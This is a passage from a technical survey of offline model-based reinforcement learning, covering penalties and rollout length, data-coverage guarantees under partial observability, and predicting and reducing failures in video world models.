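With the true dynamics, MOBILE's average score falls from 96.7 to 38.5, while RAVL's rises slightly, from 93.8 to 96.0. MOBILE's performance drops sharply on Walker2d and on two of the Hopper logs, but two of its three HalfCheetah scores hardly change.

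Sims and colleagues argue that the older penalties work mostly by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so penalizing uncertainty also discourages visits to those states. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three logs. These correlations suggest some overlap but are too weak to show that the penalties do nothing else.

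Some of their results suggest that model errors matter too. When they applied RAVL to robots that learn from camera images, keeping a penalty on model uncertainty improved performance. They also acknowledge that learned models are unusually accurate on the main benchmarks, and that the two problems may occur together elsewhere.

An edge-of-reach state can be possible, and the model can predict it correctly. The error is in the estimated value of what comes next. RAVL therefore does not remove impossible transitions from rollouts, and a high benchmark score for a method with penalties is weak evidence that the penalties detect such transitions.

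### Values of states that don't exist

An earlier paper, *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020), does link bad values to impossible states, in agents that learn from both real and simulated experience. If a faulty model predicts a state that no agent can reach, real experience never corrects that state's value. Moving a real state's value towards this "hallucinated" value can then mislead the policy.

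Their remedy runs the model backwards from a real state to predict which states and actions could have led there. It then updates the values of those earlier states using the predicted rewards and the value of the real state. A wrong prediction may therefore assign a value to a state that doesn't exist, but the values of real states are never updated from simulated ones. In an environment built to provoke the problem, this method succeeded with an imperfect model, while the three other combinations of forward or backward models and short or long updates failed. The same pattern appeared in three standard test problems. These agents could still collect real experience, so the results don't show how well the method works with a fixed log.

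### Long rollouts without penalties

If short rollouts cause the problem, longer ones are another possible remedy. After H simulated steps, the target is the sum of H discounted rewards plus γ^H times the estimated value of the last state. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. The target from a long rollout therefore depends much less on untrained values, but much more on the model.

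*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) introduces NEUBAY, a method based on this idea. It has no uncertainty penalty. It trains 100 networks and treats each as a possible version of the real environment. Each rollout uses a single network from start to finish, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn to work out which version it is in and adapt.

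In the building, some networks might predict locked doors and others unlocked ones. A policy trained on both could walk past the desk once, try door A, and go back for a card if the door is locked. Suppose a failed attempt wastes two minutes, and open doors would save one minute on each of 100 visits. Trying the door is worthwhile if the chance of open doors is above about 2%, but a pessimistic planner would never try it. Pessimism may be the better choice where one failure could be disastrous, as in medicine, and Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalties there.

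A test of the principle used a slot machine with two arms and a log containing only pulls of the first arm, which paid out half the time. Policies with a heavy penalty never pulled the second arm. The policy without a penalty tried it briefly, losing a little when that arm was worse and gaining a lot when it was better.

NEUBAY still uses disagreement, but only to end a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task. Stricter thresholds made the results much worse.

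| Rollout stops when disagreement exceeds | Average score on 12 D4RL logs |
|---|---|
| The highest value in the log | 80.1 |
| The 99.9th percentile of the log | 69.6 |
| The 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| The 90th percentile | 22.5 |

If simulated steps were like logged ones, a cutoff at the 90th percentile would end a rollout after about ten steps on average, when the last value estimate still has a weight of about 0.9. In the runs that failed, the estimated values were far too high, as we would expect from Sims and colleagues' account. Removing doubtful predictions can thus do harm when nothing else limits the estimated values. MOReL avoids this because its halt state has a fixed low value and needs no estimate. Ni and colleagues note that MOReL's rollouts can last up to 500 steps, so we may learn little about it from the test of short rollouts under the true dynamics.

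Long rollouts can also fail because the predicted states grow too large. In tests on HalfCheetah, an ordinary network's predicted states grew explosively after about ten steps. Ni and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a fixed overall size. This limits how far a state can move in one step, so its distance from the start can grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. Predictions then stay within a reasonable range, but a predicted position can still be inside a wall.

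NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 logs, and three of those leads were statistically significant. Its average on the D4RL robots was 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best method with built-in pessimism. The gap was much larger in AntMaze, where a simulated ant must find its way through a maze. NEUBAY averaged 28.8 there, compared with 64.9. It did best with poor or moderately varied data, and worst when the log covered a narrow range of behaviour. On one Hopper log, adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. The researchers chose settings for each log by testing policies in the true environment. This is common on these benchmarks, but real offline users can't do it.

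*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same conflict: short rollouts accumulate value errors, and long ones accumulate model errors. It proposes choosing several actions at once, so that the model can predict the state after the whole group. With groups of ten, a 100-step rollout needs only ten predictions. If each still had a 1% chance of being impossible, the share of rollouts with an impossible prediction would fall from 63% to about 10%. But ten steps are probably harder to predict than one, so the real gain would be smaller. Skipping the observations in between can also create the confounding that Rezende and colleagues found, if the logged actions depended on those observations.

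### Checking a stretch of the rollout

Disagreement about a single step can miss a problem that builds up over several. For example, a simulated visitor might move from one corridor to the next in small steps, each similar to one in the log, even though no real visitor ever took that route. Kim and Sreenath therefore compare the last eight steps of a rollout with eight-step passages from the log. They call this method in-distribution imagination.

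A small network, the encoder, turns each window of nine states and eight actions into a list of 64 numbers. It trains only on logged trajectories, and learns to give similar lists to windows that are close together in the same trajectory and different lists to windows from separate trajectories. The score for a simulated window with list z is its average distance from the ten nearest logged windows:

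d = (1/10) Σ ‖z − zⱼ‖, summed over the ten nearest zⱼ.

The researchers calculate the same score for every logged window, leaving that window out of the comparison, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores.

A rollout begins at a logged state with at least seven recorded steps before it, so the first window contains seven real steps and one simulated step. After each prediction, the method scores the window that includes the new step. If the score is at or below the threshold, the method adds the step to the training data and continues the rollout, up to a maximum of ten steps. Otherwise it discards the step and ends the rollout. The value network still estimates the reward beyond this point, because the method does not treat the cutoff as the end of the episode.

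On HalfCheetah, Kim and Sreenath measured how well several scores indicated a rollout's true error. The last column gives the chance that a high-error rollout scores higher than a low-error one.

| Score | Correlation with rollout error | Chance of ranking the high-error rollout higher |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in the ensemble | 0.31 | 63% |
| Error of the latest step | 0.58 | 72% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance between windows, without the trained encoder | 0.79 | 84% |
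| In-distribution imagination | 0.94 | 91% |

Even the true error of the latest step was a poorer guide than the distance between windows, which supports looking at several steps together. The correlation of 0.94 should be treated with some caution. Kim and Sreenath plotted averages for each step of the rollout, and both the error and the score rose almost steadily with the number of steps. If the correlation was calculated from those averages, a simple count of the steps would also correlate strongly with the error.

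The policy tests used 100 of the 1,000 available trajectories for each of three simulated robots, because the full data is enough to learn these tasks without simulated experience. Every method used the same learning algorithm, TRAC, which keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour.

| Training data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trajectories, no rollouts | 67.4 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
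| With rollouts of 5 steps | 84.6 | 79.8 | 75.2 |
| With rollouts of 10 steps | 78.9 | 72.1 | 69.4 |
| With rollouts that stop at high disagreement | 86.4 | 81.7 | 77.8 |
| With in-distribution imagination | 88.1 | 85.4 | 81.9 |
| All 1,000 trajectories, no rollouts | 93.2 | 91.5 | 88.7 |

The new method recovered about 80% of the score lost to the smaller log. Most of this gain came from using rollouts at all, since stopping them at high disagreement did nearly as well. On HalfCheetah the two methods differed by 1.7 points, less than the variation between training runs. A much better error detector therefore improved return only slightly.

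The accepted rollouts were short, averaging between 3.7 and 6.2 steps. Rollouts this short would be dangerous for NEUBAY, but they probably did not harm TRAC, because it calculates its target values from actions like those in the log and takes the lower of two estimates.

An impossible window can also be close to the data. "Collected card, A opened, B refused" differs from a real visit only in the last reply. The training data contains no impossible windows, so the encoder may not place this one far from the real ones.

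The threshold is also certain to make the opposite mistake and reject behaviour that is possible. It is set to reject about 5% of the log's own windows, all of which really occurred. It will also reject most behaviour that the log doesn't contain, whether or not the model predicts it correctly. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024), which also cuts off rollouts that stray from logged behaviour, explains that at its strictest setting a rollout may only repeat what the log contains, so even a perfectly accurate model adds nothing to the data. In the building with unlocked doors, a rule this strict would reject every rollout in which someone walks past the desk, although people could really do so.

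## How much data coverage guarantees require

The planners in the previous section estimate where a model is likely to be wrong. Theorists study how much a log must contain before they can prove that a policy learned from it, or an estimate of a policy's return, is nearly right.

### The concentrability coefficient

Most guarantees compare the learned policy with another policy, such as the best possible one. The concentrability coefficient measures how well the log covers this comparison policy:

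C = max d(s, a) / ρ(s, a), over every state s and action a that the comparison policy visits.

d(s, a) is how often the comparison policy is in state s and takes action a, and ρ(s, a) is how often that pair occurs in the log. If 90% of logged visitors collected a card at the desk, a policy of always collecting one has a coefficient of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A policy of always walking past has a coefficient of 1/0.1 = 10. If everyone in the log collected a card, the coefficient for always walking past is infinite.

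*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* summarises a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues for problems with |S| visible states and H steps. If C is the best policy's coefficient, |S|H²C/ε² samples, up to a constant factor, are enough to find a policy within ε of the best. Raising C from 1.1 to 10 therefore multiplies this bound by about nine. If C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy in the worst case, though a log that misses the best policy may still cover a good one.

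A log has full coverage if C stays below a fixed limit for every policy, and partial coverage if it does so for one good comparison policy. Full coverage requires a lot of data. Suppose a step has 1,000 combinations of state and action, and for each one, some policy reaches it with certainty. Their shares of the log at that step add up to 1, so at least one share is 0.001 or less. For the policy that reaches that combination with certainty, C is at least 1,000.

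### Planning for the worst model that fits

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, proved that partial coverage is enough for a model-based method, provided that a known set of candidate models includes the true one. Their method finds the candidate that fits the log best and keeps every candidate whose predictions on the logged steps are close to that one's. It then scores each policy by the lowest return that any remaining candidate predicts, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

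Suppose that collecting a card earns 10 whether the building's doors are locked or not, while walking past the desk earns 11 if they are unlocked and 0 if they are locked. If everyone in the log collected a card, the log fits both the model with locked doors and the model with unlocked doors. Across the two models, the lowest return is 10 for collecting a card and 0 for walking past, so the method collects a card.

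With n logged steps and |M| candidates, the following holds for every comparison policy at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

comparison policy's return − learned policy's return ≤ k √(C ln(k′|M|/δ) / n) / (1 − γ)²,

where k and k′ are fixed constants and γ is the discount factor. Halving the bound takes four times as much data.

If the true model is among those that remain, the lowest predicted return of any policy is no higher than its true return. The method chooses the policy whose lowest predicted return is highest, so the learned policy's true return is at least the comparison policy's lowest predicted return. The learned policy therefore falls short of the comparison policy by no more than the amount by which the method underestimates the comparison policy's return. This amount depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy.

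The C in this bound can also be smaller than the plain ratio. It is the largest factor by which any candidate model's average squared error can grow between the log and the comparison policy. Suppose the log includes visitors without cards at door A but never at door B. The plain ratio is infinite for a policy that sends them to B. But if both doors have the same kind of lock in every candidate model, any candidate that is wrong about B is equally wrong about A. The error can then be detected from the log, and C is finite. This improvement depends on the analyst's choice of candidate models, and a poor choice makes it unreliable.

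Searching over all policies and models is also hard in practice. Uehara and Sun offer a more practical version that samples models from a Bayesian posterior, but its guarantee holds only on average over the prior.

### When the history is the state

If the state is hidden, an analyst can apply the same theory by treating the whole history as the state, but the coefficient may become enormous. Jiang and Xie's example of the curse of horizon, described earlier, has one visible state, and the loggers choose between two actions at random, so the coefficient is only 2. With histories as states, the coefficient for a policy that follows a fixed sequence of H actions is 2^H, which is about a million when H is 20.

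Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023), in *Offline RL with Observation Histories*, analysed pessimistic value iteration in this setting. For a history τ and action a, the method estimates

Q(τ, a) = average logged reward − c(τ, a) + expected value of the next history,

where the penalty c shrinks as the log contains more records of τ and a. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term in the bound on lost return is

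√(C K H³ / N),

where K is the number of possible histories and N the number of records. With two possible observations at each of 20 steps, K is more than a million, so the bound is useless for most logs even when C is 1. Hong and colleagues argue that no offline algorithm can avoid this cost unless it can generalise to unseen histories, because it can only guess after them. The chance of meeting such a history is the missing mass discussed earlier.

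Treating histories as states also prevents stitching, which means combining parts of different trajectories. Suppose one visitor takes the left corridor to the lobby and then gets lost, while another takes the slower right corridor to the lobby and then finds the exit. If the state is just "in the lobby", the learner can combine the first visitor's route to the lobby with the second visitor's route to the exit. If the state is the whole history, "left, lobby" and "right, lobby" are different states, and the log contains no visit that reaches the exit from "left, lobby".

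The remedy is to group histories that require the same decisions. K then becomes the number of groups, and the bound gains a term for errors in the grouping. In the earlier example of a button that locks and unlocks a door, about a million histories of 20 choices reduce to two groups, "locked" and "unlocked". The coefficient can also fall. For a policy with a fixed sequence of presses, it drops from 2^20 to 4, because after the first step each combination of lock position and choice makes up a quarter of a random log.

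To find the groups, Hong and colleagues train a network to place two histories close together if they lead to similar rewards and next observations. The exact distances depend on the true environment and the best policy, so they use learned substitutes for both in training.

They added this objective to conservative Q-learning, a model-free method that lowers the values of actions missing from the log. In a maze with camera images, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.71 when the agent started in a random room, but this gain is well within the spread of the results. When the agent started in the farthest room, the average rose from 0.43 to 0.58. In the word game Wordle, the objective made almost no difference to a similar method, which was already learning suitable groups without it.

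### Belief coverage and outcome revealing

Grouping histories by the beliefs they imply about a hidden state weakens the requirements. Zhang and Jiang use three constants. Under the first, C_A, the behaviour policy must choose each action with probability at least 1/C_A after every history.

Belief coverage requires the logged histories to produce sufficiently varied beliefs. Write b for the belief as a column of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and average the matrix b bᵀ over the logged histories:

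Σ = E[b bᵀ], C_bel = 1 / (smallest eigenvalue of Σ).

The smallest eigenvalue is zero if some difference between hidden states never shows up in the beliefs. The table gives C_bel just before door A, where the hidden state is whether the visitor has a card.

| Log | Beliefs (card, no card) | C_bel |
|---|---|---|
| Records the desk; half the visitors collect a card | (1, 0) or (0, 1), equally often | 2 |
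| Records the desk; 99 in 100 collect a card | (1, 0) in 99% of visits, (0, 1) in 1% | 100 |
| Records the desk; everyone collects a card | always (1, 0) | infinite |
| Omits the desk; half the visitors collect a card | always (0.5, 0.5) | infinite |

Belief coverage therefore fails both when a kind of history never occurred and when nobody recorded the variable that matters.

Outcome revealing requires later events to provide evidence about the hidden state. Let U(f, s) be the probability of the future f, given hidden state s, when the behaviour policy keeps choosing the actions. Let Z be the diagonal matrix of U's row sums. Then

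R = Uᵀ Z⁻¹ U, C_rev = ‖R⁻¹‖₁,

where the norm is the largest column sum of absolute values. If a door opens for every cardholder and nobody else, R is the identity matrix and C_rev is 1. If the door opens for 75% of cardholders and 25% of others, C_rev is 4. If it opens for everyone, R has no inverse and the requirement fails. "Single-step" revealing means that the current observation alone provides this evidence, while "multi-step" revealing allows it to come from the rest of the trajectory.

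### Why a model can succeed where model-free evaluation fails

Zhang and Jiang call an evaluation method model-free if it looks up the new policy's choices only for histories that appear in the log. Importance weighting and most other standard methods without a transition model work this way. Their example shows the drawback of this restriction.

A player chooses left or right 21 times. Only the last choice affects the return, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. Two policies both go left 20 times, then the first goes left again and the second goes right. After any history that contains a right, the two policies behave identically. Their returns are 1 and 0, but a model-free method can tell them apart only if the log contains a trajectory that starts with 20 lefts, which happens in about one random trajectory in a million. In general, the number of trajectories needed grows as 2^H, where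 H is the number of choices.

In this example, the environment is completely known and every coverage constant is small. Anyone with a model can simulate each policy once to find its return. The problem is hard only because looking up the policy's choices is restricted.

When the environment is unknown, Zhang and Jiang use the maximum-likelihood method described earlier, after discarding candidate models that fail the revealing condition. With n trajectories, the error in the predicted return is at most a constant times

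H² C_rev² C_A C_bel √(ln(|M|/δ) / n).

If the constants stay the same, doubling the number of steps, H, requires 16 times as many trajectories. If the requirement grew as 2^H instead, going from 20 steps to 40 would multiply it by about a million. The table shows when a guarantee is possible with a number of trajectories that grows only as a power of H and the constants.

| Behaviour policy | Policy to evaluate | Revealing | Model-free | Model-based |
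|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the past | Ignores the past | Single-step or multi-step | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores the past | Uses the history | Single-step or multi-step | No | Yes |
| Uses the history | Uses the history | Single-step | No | Yes |
| Uses the history | Uses the history | Multi-step | No | Open until 2026 |

### Loggers with a memory

Zhang and Jiang conjectured that the answer in the open case was no. Jajoo proved the conjecture in September 2026 in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*.

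In Jajoo's example, a walker moves along one of two lanes that look identical. At each step, the walker either continues in the same lane or takes a gate to lane 0 or a gate to lane 1. The two candidate environments differ only in whether continuing at the first step puts the walker in lane 0 or lane 1. The final reward is 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1. The new policy always continues, so its expected return is 1/4 in one environment and 3/4 in the other.

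The logger starts at random and then tends to repeat its actions. After passing through a gate, it chooses the same gate again with probability 2/3. Its next action is therefore good evidence about the current lane, which satisfies the revealing condition. But the first gate removes all information about where the first step led, so only trajectories without gates can distinguish the two environments, and these make up (1/3)(2/3)^(H−2) of the log.

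| Steps | Trajectories without gates | Trajectories needed for the right answer 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 43 |
| 12 | 0.6% | 1,110 |
| 20 | 0.02% | 28,441 |
| 24 | 0.004% | 143,982 |

The best possible estimator, which is given both candidates in full, needs this many trajectories. Throughout, C_A is 6, C_bel is at most 3, and C_rev is less than 4. If the log came from the new policy instead, seven trajectories would be enough, whatever their length. Jajoo checked the main proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

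In a variant where the final reward always equals the lane number, this uncertainty produces impossible predictions. With 24 steps and 10,000 trajectories, even the best estimator picks the wrong environment about 32% of the time. A model of the wrong environment then gives probability 1 to a final reward that can't follow 23 continues.

*Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently reached the same conclusion in October. Its example addresses a possible objection to Jajoo's example, in which the evidence about the current lane comes mainly from the logger's own actions. In the newer example, the observations alone reveal the hidden state, but the number of trajectories required still grows as 4^(H−1). With 10 steps and 50,000 trajectories, any estimator has at least a 3/8 chance of missing the true return by more than 1/8 in one of the two candidate environments.

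The two papers settle the case as Zhang and Jiang stated it, with a revealing condition that averages over all histories leading to the same hidden state. A logger with memory can behave differently after each of those histories, so a stronger condition that holds for each history separately could still make evaluation tractable. Luo and colleagues prove one such result for cases where later observations give a correct and not too noisy estimate of the new policy's future reward after every history.

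An analyst can expose the problem by including the logger's memory in the hidden state. In Jajoo's example, "no gate so far" then becomes a separate, rare state, and by step 24 C_bel is at least 22,000 instead of 3.

Better recording can also solve this problem. Luo and colleagues show that the number of trajectories needed no longer depends on H if a fixed share of them includes one noisy measurement of the hidden bit before the first reset. If the sensor has an unknown bias, these early measurements don't help unless the log also includes some taken just after a reset, when the true distribution is known, to calibrate the sensor.

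### Grouping similar beliefs

In *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, Zhu and Lu (2026) group histories whose beliefs are close and require the data to cover only the groups. With two hidden states, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, so ten intervals of width 0.1 are enough for histories of any length. But the number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of hidden states.

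This works only if similar beliefs lead to similar actions and similar future rewards. The best policy's value always changes gradually with the belief, but other policies can be very sensitive to it. For example, a policy that tries the door only if the probability of having a card is above 0.5 will try it at 0.51 but not at 0.49.

The guarantees also improve slowly with more data. In Zhu and Lu's main example, the error bound shrinks as the eighth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 256 times as much data. The method in that example needs two independent next steps from the same belief, which an ordinary log rarely contains. A second method avoids this requirement but assumes that the effect of old events on the policies' choices fades quickly. Jajoo's logger violates that assumption because its last gate can affect its choices after any number of steps.

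### Limits for value functions

Many model-free methods start with a set of candidate value functions instead of candidate models. Theorists often assume that the set contains Q*, the value function of the best policy. They may also assume Bellman completeness, which means that adding the immediate reward to any candidate's value for the next state gives a function that is also in the set. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that these two assumptions are not sufficient under partial coverage.

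In their example, a player first chooses between two actions. One earns 1 half the time, and the other does so slightly more often, by a margin Δ. The better action leads through one of many intermediate states to room B, and the worse one leads to room A. The logged action earns 1 in room B and nothing in room A. Room A also has two actions that are missing from the log. One earns 1 and the other loses 2.

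A player who knows the right action can earn a reward of 1 in either room, so even the true value function is the same for both. But a player who has only the log can't safely earn the reward in room A and has to work out how to reach room B. One method is to measure the difference in the first reward, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or 10,000 if Δ is 0.01. The other is to find the same intermediate state in two separate records, which takes about as many samples as the square root of the number of states. A wrong first choice reduces the total reward by about 1, however small Δ is.

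This is compatible with Uehara and Sun's theorem. A set of candidate models for this game would need one model for each way of dividing the intermediate states between the two rooms, so ln|M| would grow in proportion to the number of states.

Liu and colleagues also show that pessimism about value functions can lead to a poor choice. Suppose two candidates fit the log. In the first, action x earns 1 and action y earns 0. In the second, x earns 0.49 and y earns 0.51. Uehara and Sun's rule compares the worst case for each action, so it chooses x and loses at most 0.02. Some value-based methods pick the candidate whose best action earns least, which is the second, and then choose y because it earns more there. That choice loses 1 if the first candidate is true.

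The problem can become learnable again under extra conditions, such as a clear gap in value between the best action and the next best in every state, or a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

### What a log can confirm

A practitioner can test some of these assumptions, but a log can refute most of them more easily than it can confirm them.

| Assumption | What the log can show |
|---|---|
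| The log covers a particular policy's histories | The exact ratio for each recorded history, if the analyst has both policies' action probabilities and no hidden variable influenced the logged actions |
| The log covers the states that the policy visits | An estimate, because those visits depend on the environment |
| The loggers ignored the past | A violation, if earlier events help predict their actions given the current observation |
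| Belief coverage and outcome revealing | Values calculated from a fitted model, which may itself be wrong |
| The candidates include the true model | A violation, if every candidate predicts new data poorly |
| Old events stop mattering | A violation, if longer histories improve predictions on new data |

The first check is the most useful because anyone who proposes walking past the desk can count how many logged visitors did so. Belief coverage is harder to check. If the log omits the desk and door A is unlocked, a fitted model may need only one hidden state before door A, and C_bel would look perfect there.

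### Accurate returns and impossible visits

All these guarantees concern returns, and predicting returns accurately doesn't limit I, the total probability a model assigns to impossible outcomes. The earlier weighted model of the building predicted exactly the right return even though 18% of its rollouts were impossible. The simulation lemma shows that accurate transitions lead to accurate returns, but not the reverse.

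A pessimistic method may rely on impossible predictions. In the building with unlocked doors, Uehara and Sun's method evaluates "walk past the desk" using the model in which the doors are locked. That model predicts two refusals that can't happen, so I is 1 at both doors. The theorem still holds because it compares the learned policy only with policies that the log covers.

Zhang and Jiang's proof does contain a result about whole trajectories. If the behaviour policy chooses the actions, the fitted model q and the true environment p satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

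Σ |q(τ) − p(τ)| ≤ √(k ln(|M|/δ) / n), summed over every possible trajectory τ,

for some constant k. Impossible trajectories have p = 0, so the model gives them a total probability of at most half this bound. The later steps of the proof, which extend the result to a new policy's return, seem to work for whole trajectories too, but they multiply the bound by C_A, C_bel and powers of C_rev and H. If everyone in the log collected a card, C_bel is infinite, and the proof gives no limit on impossible predictions about visitors who walk past the desk.

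## Predicting and reducing failures in video world models

Nobody can calculate the coverage constants from the previous section for a model that predicts camera images, because there are too many possible images and histories. Researchers instead look for signs of failure in the model's output, then test whether more data removes the failures.

An action-conditioned video world model is a transition model whose observations are video frames. Given the recent frames and an action, such as a key press or a robot arm movement, it generates the next frame in three stages. An encoder compresses each frame into a short list of numbers called a code. A dynamics model predicts the next code from the earlier codes and the actions. A decoder then turns the predicted code into an image. In a rollout, a mistake in one code can affect every later frame.

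In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) studied the failures of each stage. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games. The dataset records every action and reward, and each task comes with a simulator that gives the true outcome of any action. The recorded behaviour includes expert play, random actions and people playing with a keyboard. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 tasks and kept the other ten for later tests.

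### Three kinds of failure

A perceptual failure happens before the model predicts anything. When the encoder and decoder reconstruct an unseen maze, they may put the player and the goal in the right places but show the walls of a maze from the training data. Even a perfect dynamics model would then predict movement through the wrong maze.

In an action-marginalised failure, the video looks plausible but barely depends on the action. The model predicts an average over the actions in the log. If players in the log moved left 70% of the time, about 70% of the model's samples show movement to the left, whichever key the user presses. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among recordings and measure how much the prediction error rises. They count the actions as ignored if the error rises by less than 10%.

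A scene-diverging failure occurs when something physically implausible happens during a rollout. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, the ball may teleport back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang measure rollout quality against a trivial prediction that repeats the last real frame:

gain = 10 log₁₀(squared error of the repeated frame / squared error of the rollout).

Gain is measured in decibels (dB). A gain of 3 dB means that the rollout has half the squared error of the repeated frame, and a rollout counts as divergent if its gain is zero or negative. Gain measures how close the pixels are, so it can miss impossible events that involve very few pixels, such as a ball teleporting.

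### Three warning signals

Each signal comes from the trained model itself and requires no true outcomes. The re-encoding residual takes a predicted code ẑ, decodes it into an image, encodes that image again and measures the change:

u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖.

A code for a strange or garbled image tends to change more than a code for a familiar one.

Much like a diffusion model, the dynamics model generates a code by refining random noise in several steps. Flow instability, u_f, is the average change in the model's estimate of the finished code during the second half of those steps.

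The variation between seeds, u_s, measures how much the predicted code changes when the model repeats a prediction with the same history and action but different random noise. It resembles disagreement in an ensemble but needs only one network.

All three signals also rise when a lot is moving, even if the predictions are good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each signal by m, the typical change in the code from one frame to the next. A signal of 6 in a busy scene with m = 3 becomes 2, while a signal of 2 in a quiet scene with m = 0.5 becomes 4, so the quiet scene gets the stronger warning.

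On 9,000 sequences of 24 frames that were not in the training data, each corrected signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the gain. The correction itself may cause part of this correlation. When little moves, repeating the last frame is hard to improve on, so the gain tends to be low, and dividing by a small m makes the signal high. The next table compares the signals with simpler predictors by the chance that each ranks a case with the failure above a case without it. Guessing would score 50%.

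| Predictor | Actions ignored | Rollout divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding residual, corrected | 89% | 92% |
| Flow instability, corrected | 87% | 94% |
| Flow instability, uncorrected | 75% | 85% |
| Variation between seeds, corrected | 87% | 93% |
| Scene motion alone | 80% | 93% |
| Distance to the nearest training data | 81% | 73% |
| Number of training frames for the task | 60% | 53% |

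Scene motion alone predicts divergence about as well as the signals do. The signals are more useful for finding ignored actions.

The signals can miss a confident mistake, just as an ensemble trained only on cardholders can. Every random seed may show door A opening for a visitor without a card, and the image of an open door would survive re-encoding because it is familiar. Conversely, the seeds should disagree when the outcome really is uncertain, such as when the video doesn't show who has a card.

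### Equal sampling across tasks

The 20 tasks with the most data supply 26% of the training frames, and the 20 with the least supply 0.7%. Ordinary training draws frames at random, so it rarely trains the model on tasks with little data. Hansen and Wang continued training the model but drew equally from every task, a method they call coverage-aware training. On new trajectories from the 200 training tasks, the average gain rose by 0.88 dB, equivalent to about 18% less squared error.

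The extra training may account for some of the 0.88 dB improvement. The improvement was 0.42 dB when only the encoder and decoder trained with equal sampling, and 0.68 dB when only the dynamics model did. Every version had the same number of extra training steps. If the effects add up, extra training with ordinary sampling would have given 0.42 + 0.68 − 0.88 = 0.22 dB, which leaves 0.66 dB for the change in sampling.

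Equal sampling did not improve predictions for the ten unseen tasks, because resampling a log can't add images that the log doesn't contain. The gain was −12.44 dB before and −12.52 dB after, so the squared error remained about 18 times that of a repeated frame.

### Collecting data where the signal is high

For the unseen tasks, Hansen and Wang collected 50 new trajectories per task and trained the model further on them, together with new data from ten familiar tasks. In their targeted method, the model predicted the outcomes of candidate sequences of 32 actions, and the simulator carried out the sequence with the highest corrected re-encoding residual. The search started again after 16 steps. The other methods used no action, random actions, an expert policy or human play.

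The planning score in the table is the average reward, from 0 to 1, that a planner gets when it uses the model to choose actions.

| New data for the unseen tasks | Rollout gain (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions, no model) | – | 0.118 |
| None (model with equal sampling) | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No action | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Chosen by the warning signal | +3.00 | 0.325 |
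| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | +4.02 | 0.390 |

The targeted data closed 57% of the gap between the planning score without new data and the score with expert or human data, and it required neither an expert nor a human.

Better prediction didn't always improve planning. Further training on random actions improved the rollouts by about 15 dB, but the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. This is probably because the planner starts its search from the actions of a policy that imitates the training data. If the further training also taught that policy to imitate random actions, the search would start from worse actions, while expert data would make it start from better ones. The planning scores are also noisy because they come from only three episodes per task. On the ten familiar tasks, training on all the data combined gave a score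 of 0.308 and training on human play alone gave 0.384, although the rollouts were equally good.

Which data gave the best rollouts depended on the test. In tests on expert trajectories, the targeted and expert data were practically tied, at 2.66 and 2.64 dB. In tests on human play, human data did best, at 5.58 dB, and random actions did slightly better than the targeted method, at 3.59 against 3.35 dB.

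### Is it mainly a coverage problem?

Hansen and Wang argue that these failures come mainly from gaps in coverage. Their interventions are stronger evidence for this than the correlations, because they changed only the network's training and not its design. The interventions also show that most of the failure on unseen tasks came from images that the encoder and decoder could not represent. When the researchers trained only the dynamics model on the new random-action data and left the encoder and decoder unchanged, the gain on unseen tasks stayed at −11.29 dB. Training all three stages raised it to +2.66 dB.

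Tests of existing encoders support the same conclusion. Hansen and Wang measured how accurately several encoder-decoder pairs reproduced single frames, where more decibels mean a smaller error. Their own pair scored 38.3 dB on familiar tasks and 17.3 dB on unseen ones. Wan 2.1, a pair trained on far more varied video, scored 36.5 and 36.6 dB. With the new data, their own pair reached 38.0 dB on the unseen tasks. Because Wan 2.1 also differs in design, only the improvement in Hansen and Wang's own pair isolates the effect of data. They didn't test rollouts with Wan 2.1, so the dynamics model might still fail to predict movement in a new maze even if the encoder reproduces the maze accurately.

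The researchers never varied the size or structure of the dynamics model, so the experiments don't show that coverage matters more than design. Equal sampling compensates for differences in the number of frames per task, and that number also barely predicted failure. A thousand nearly identical frames may cover less than fifty varied ones do, so "coverage" has to mean something more specific than quantity, which makes the claim harder to test.

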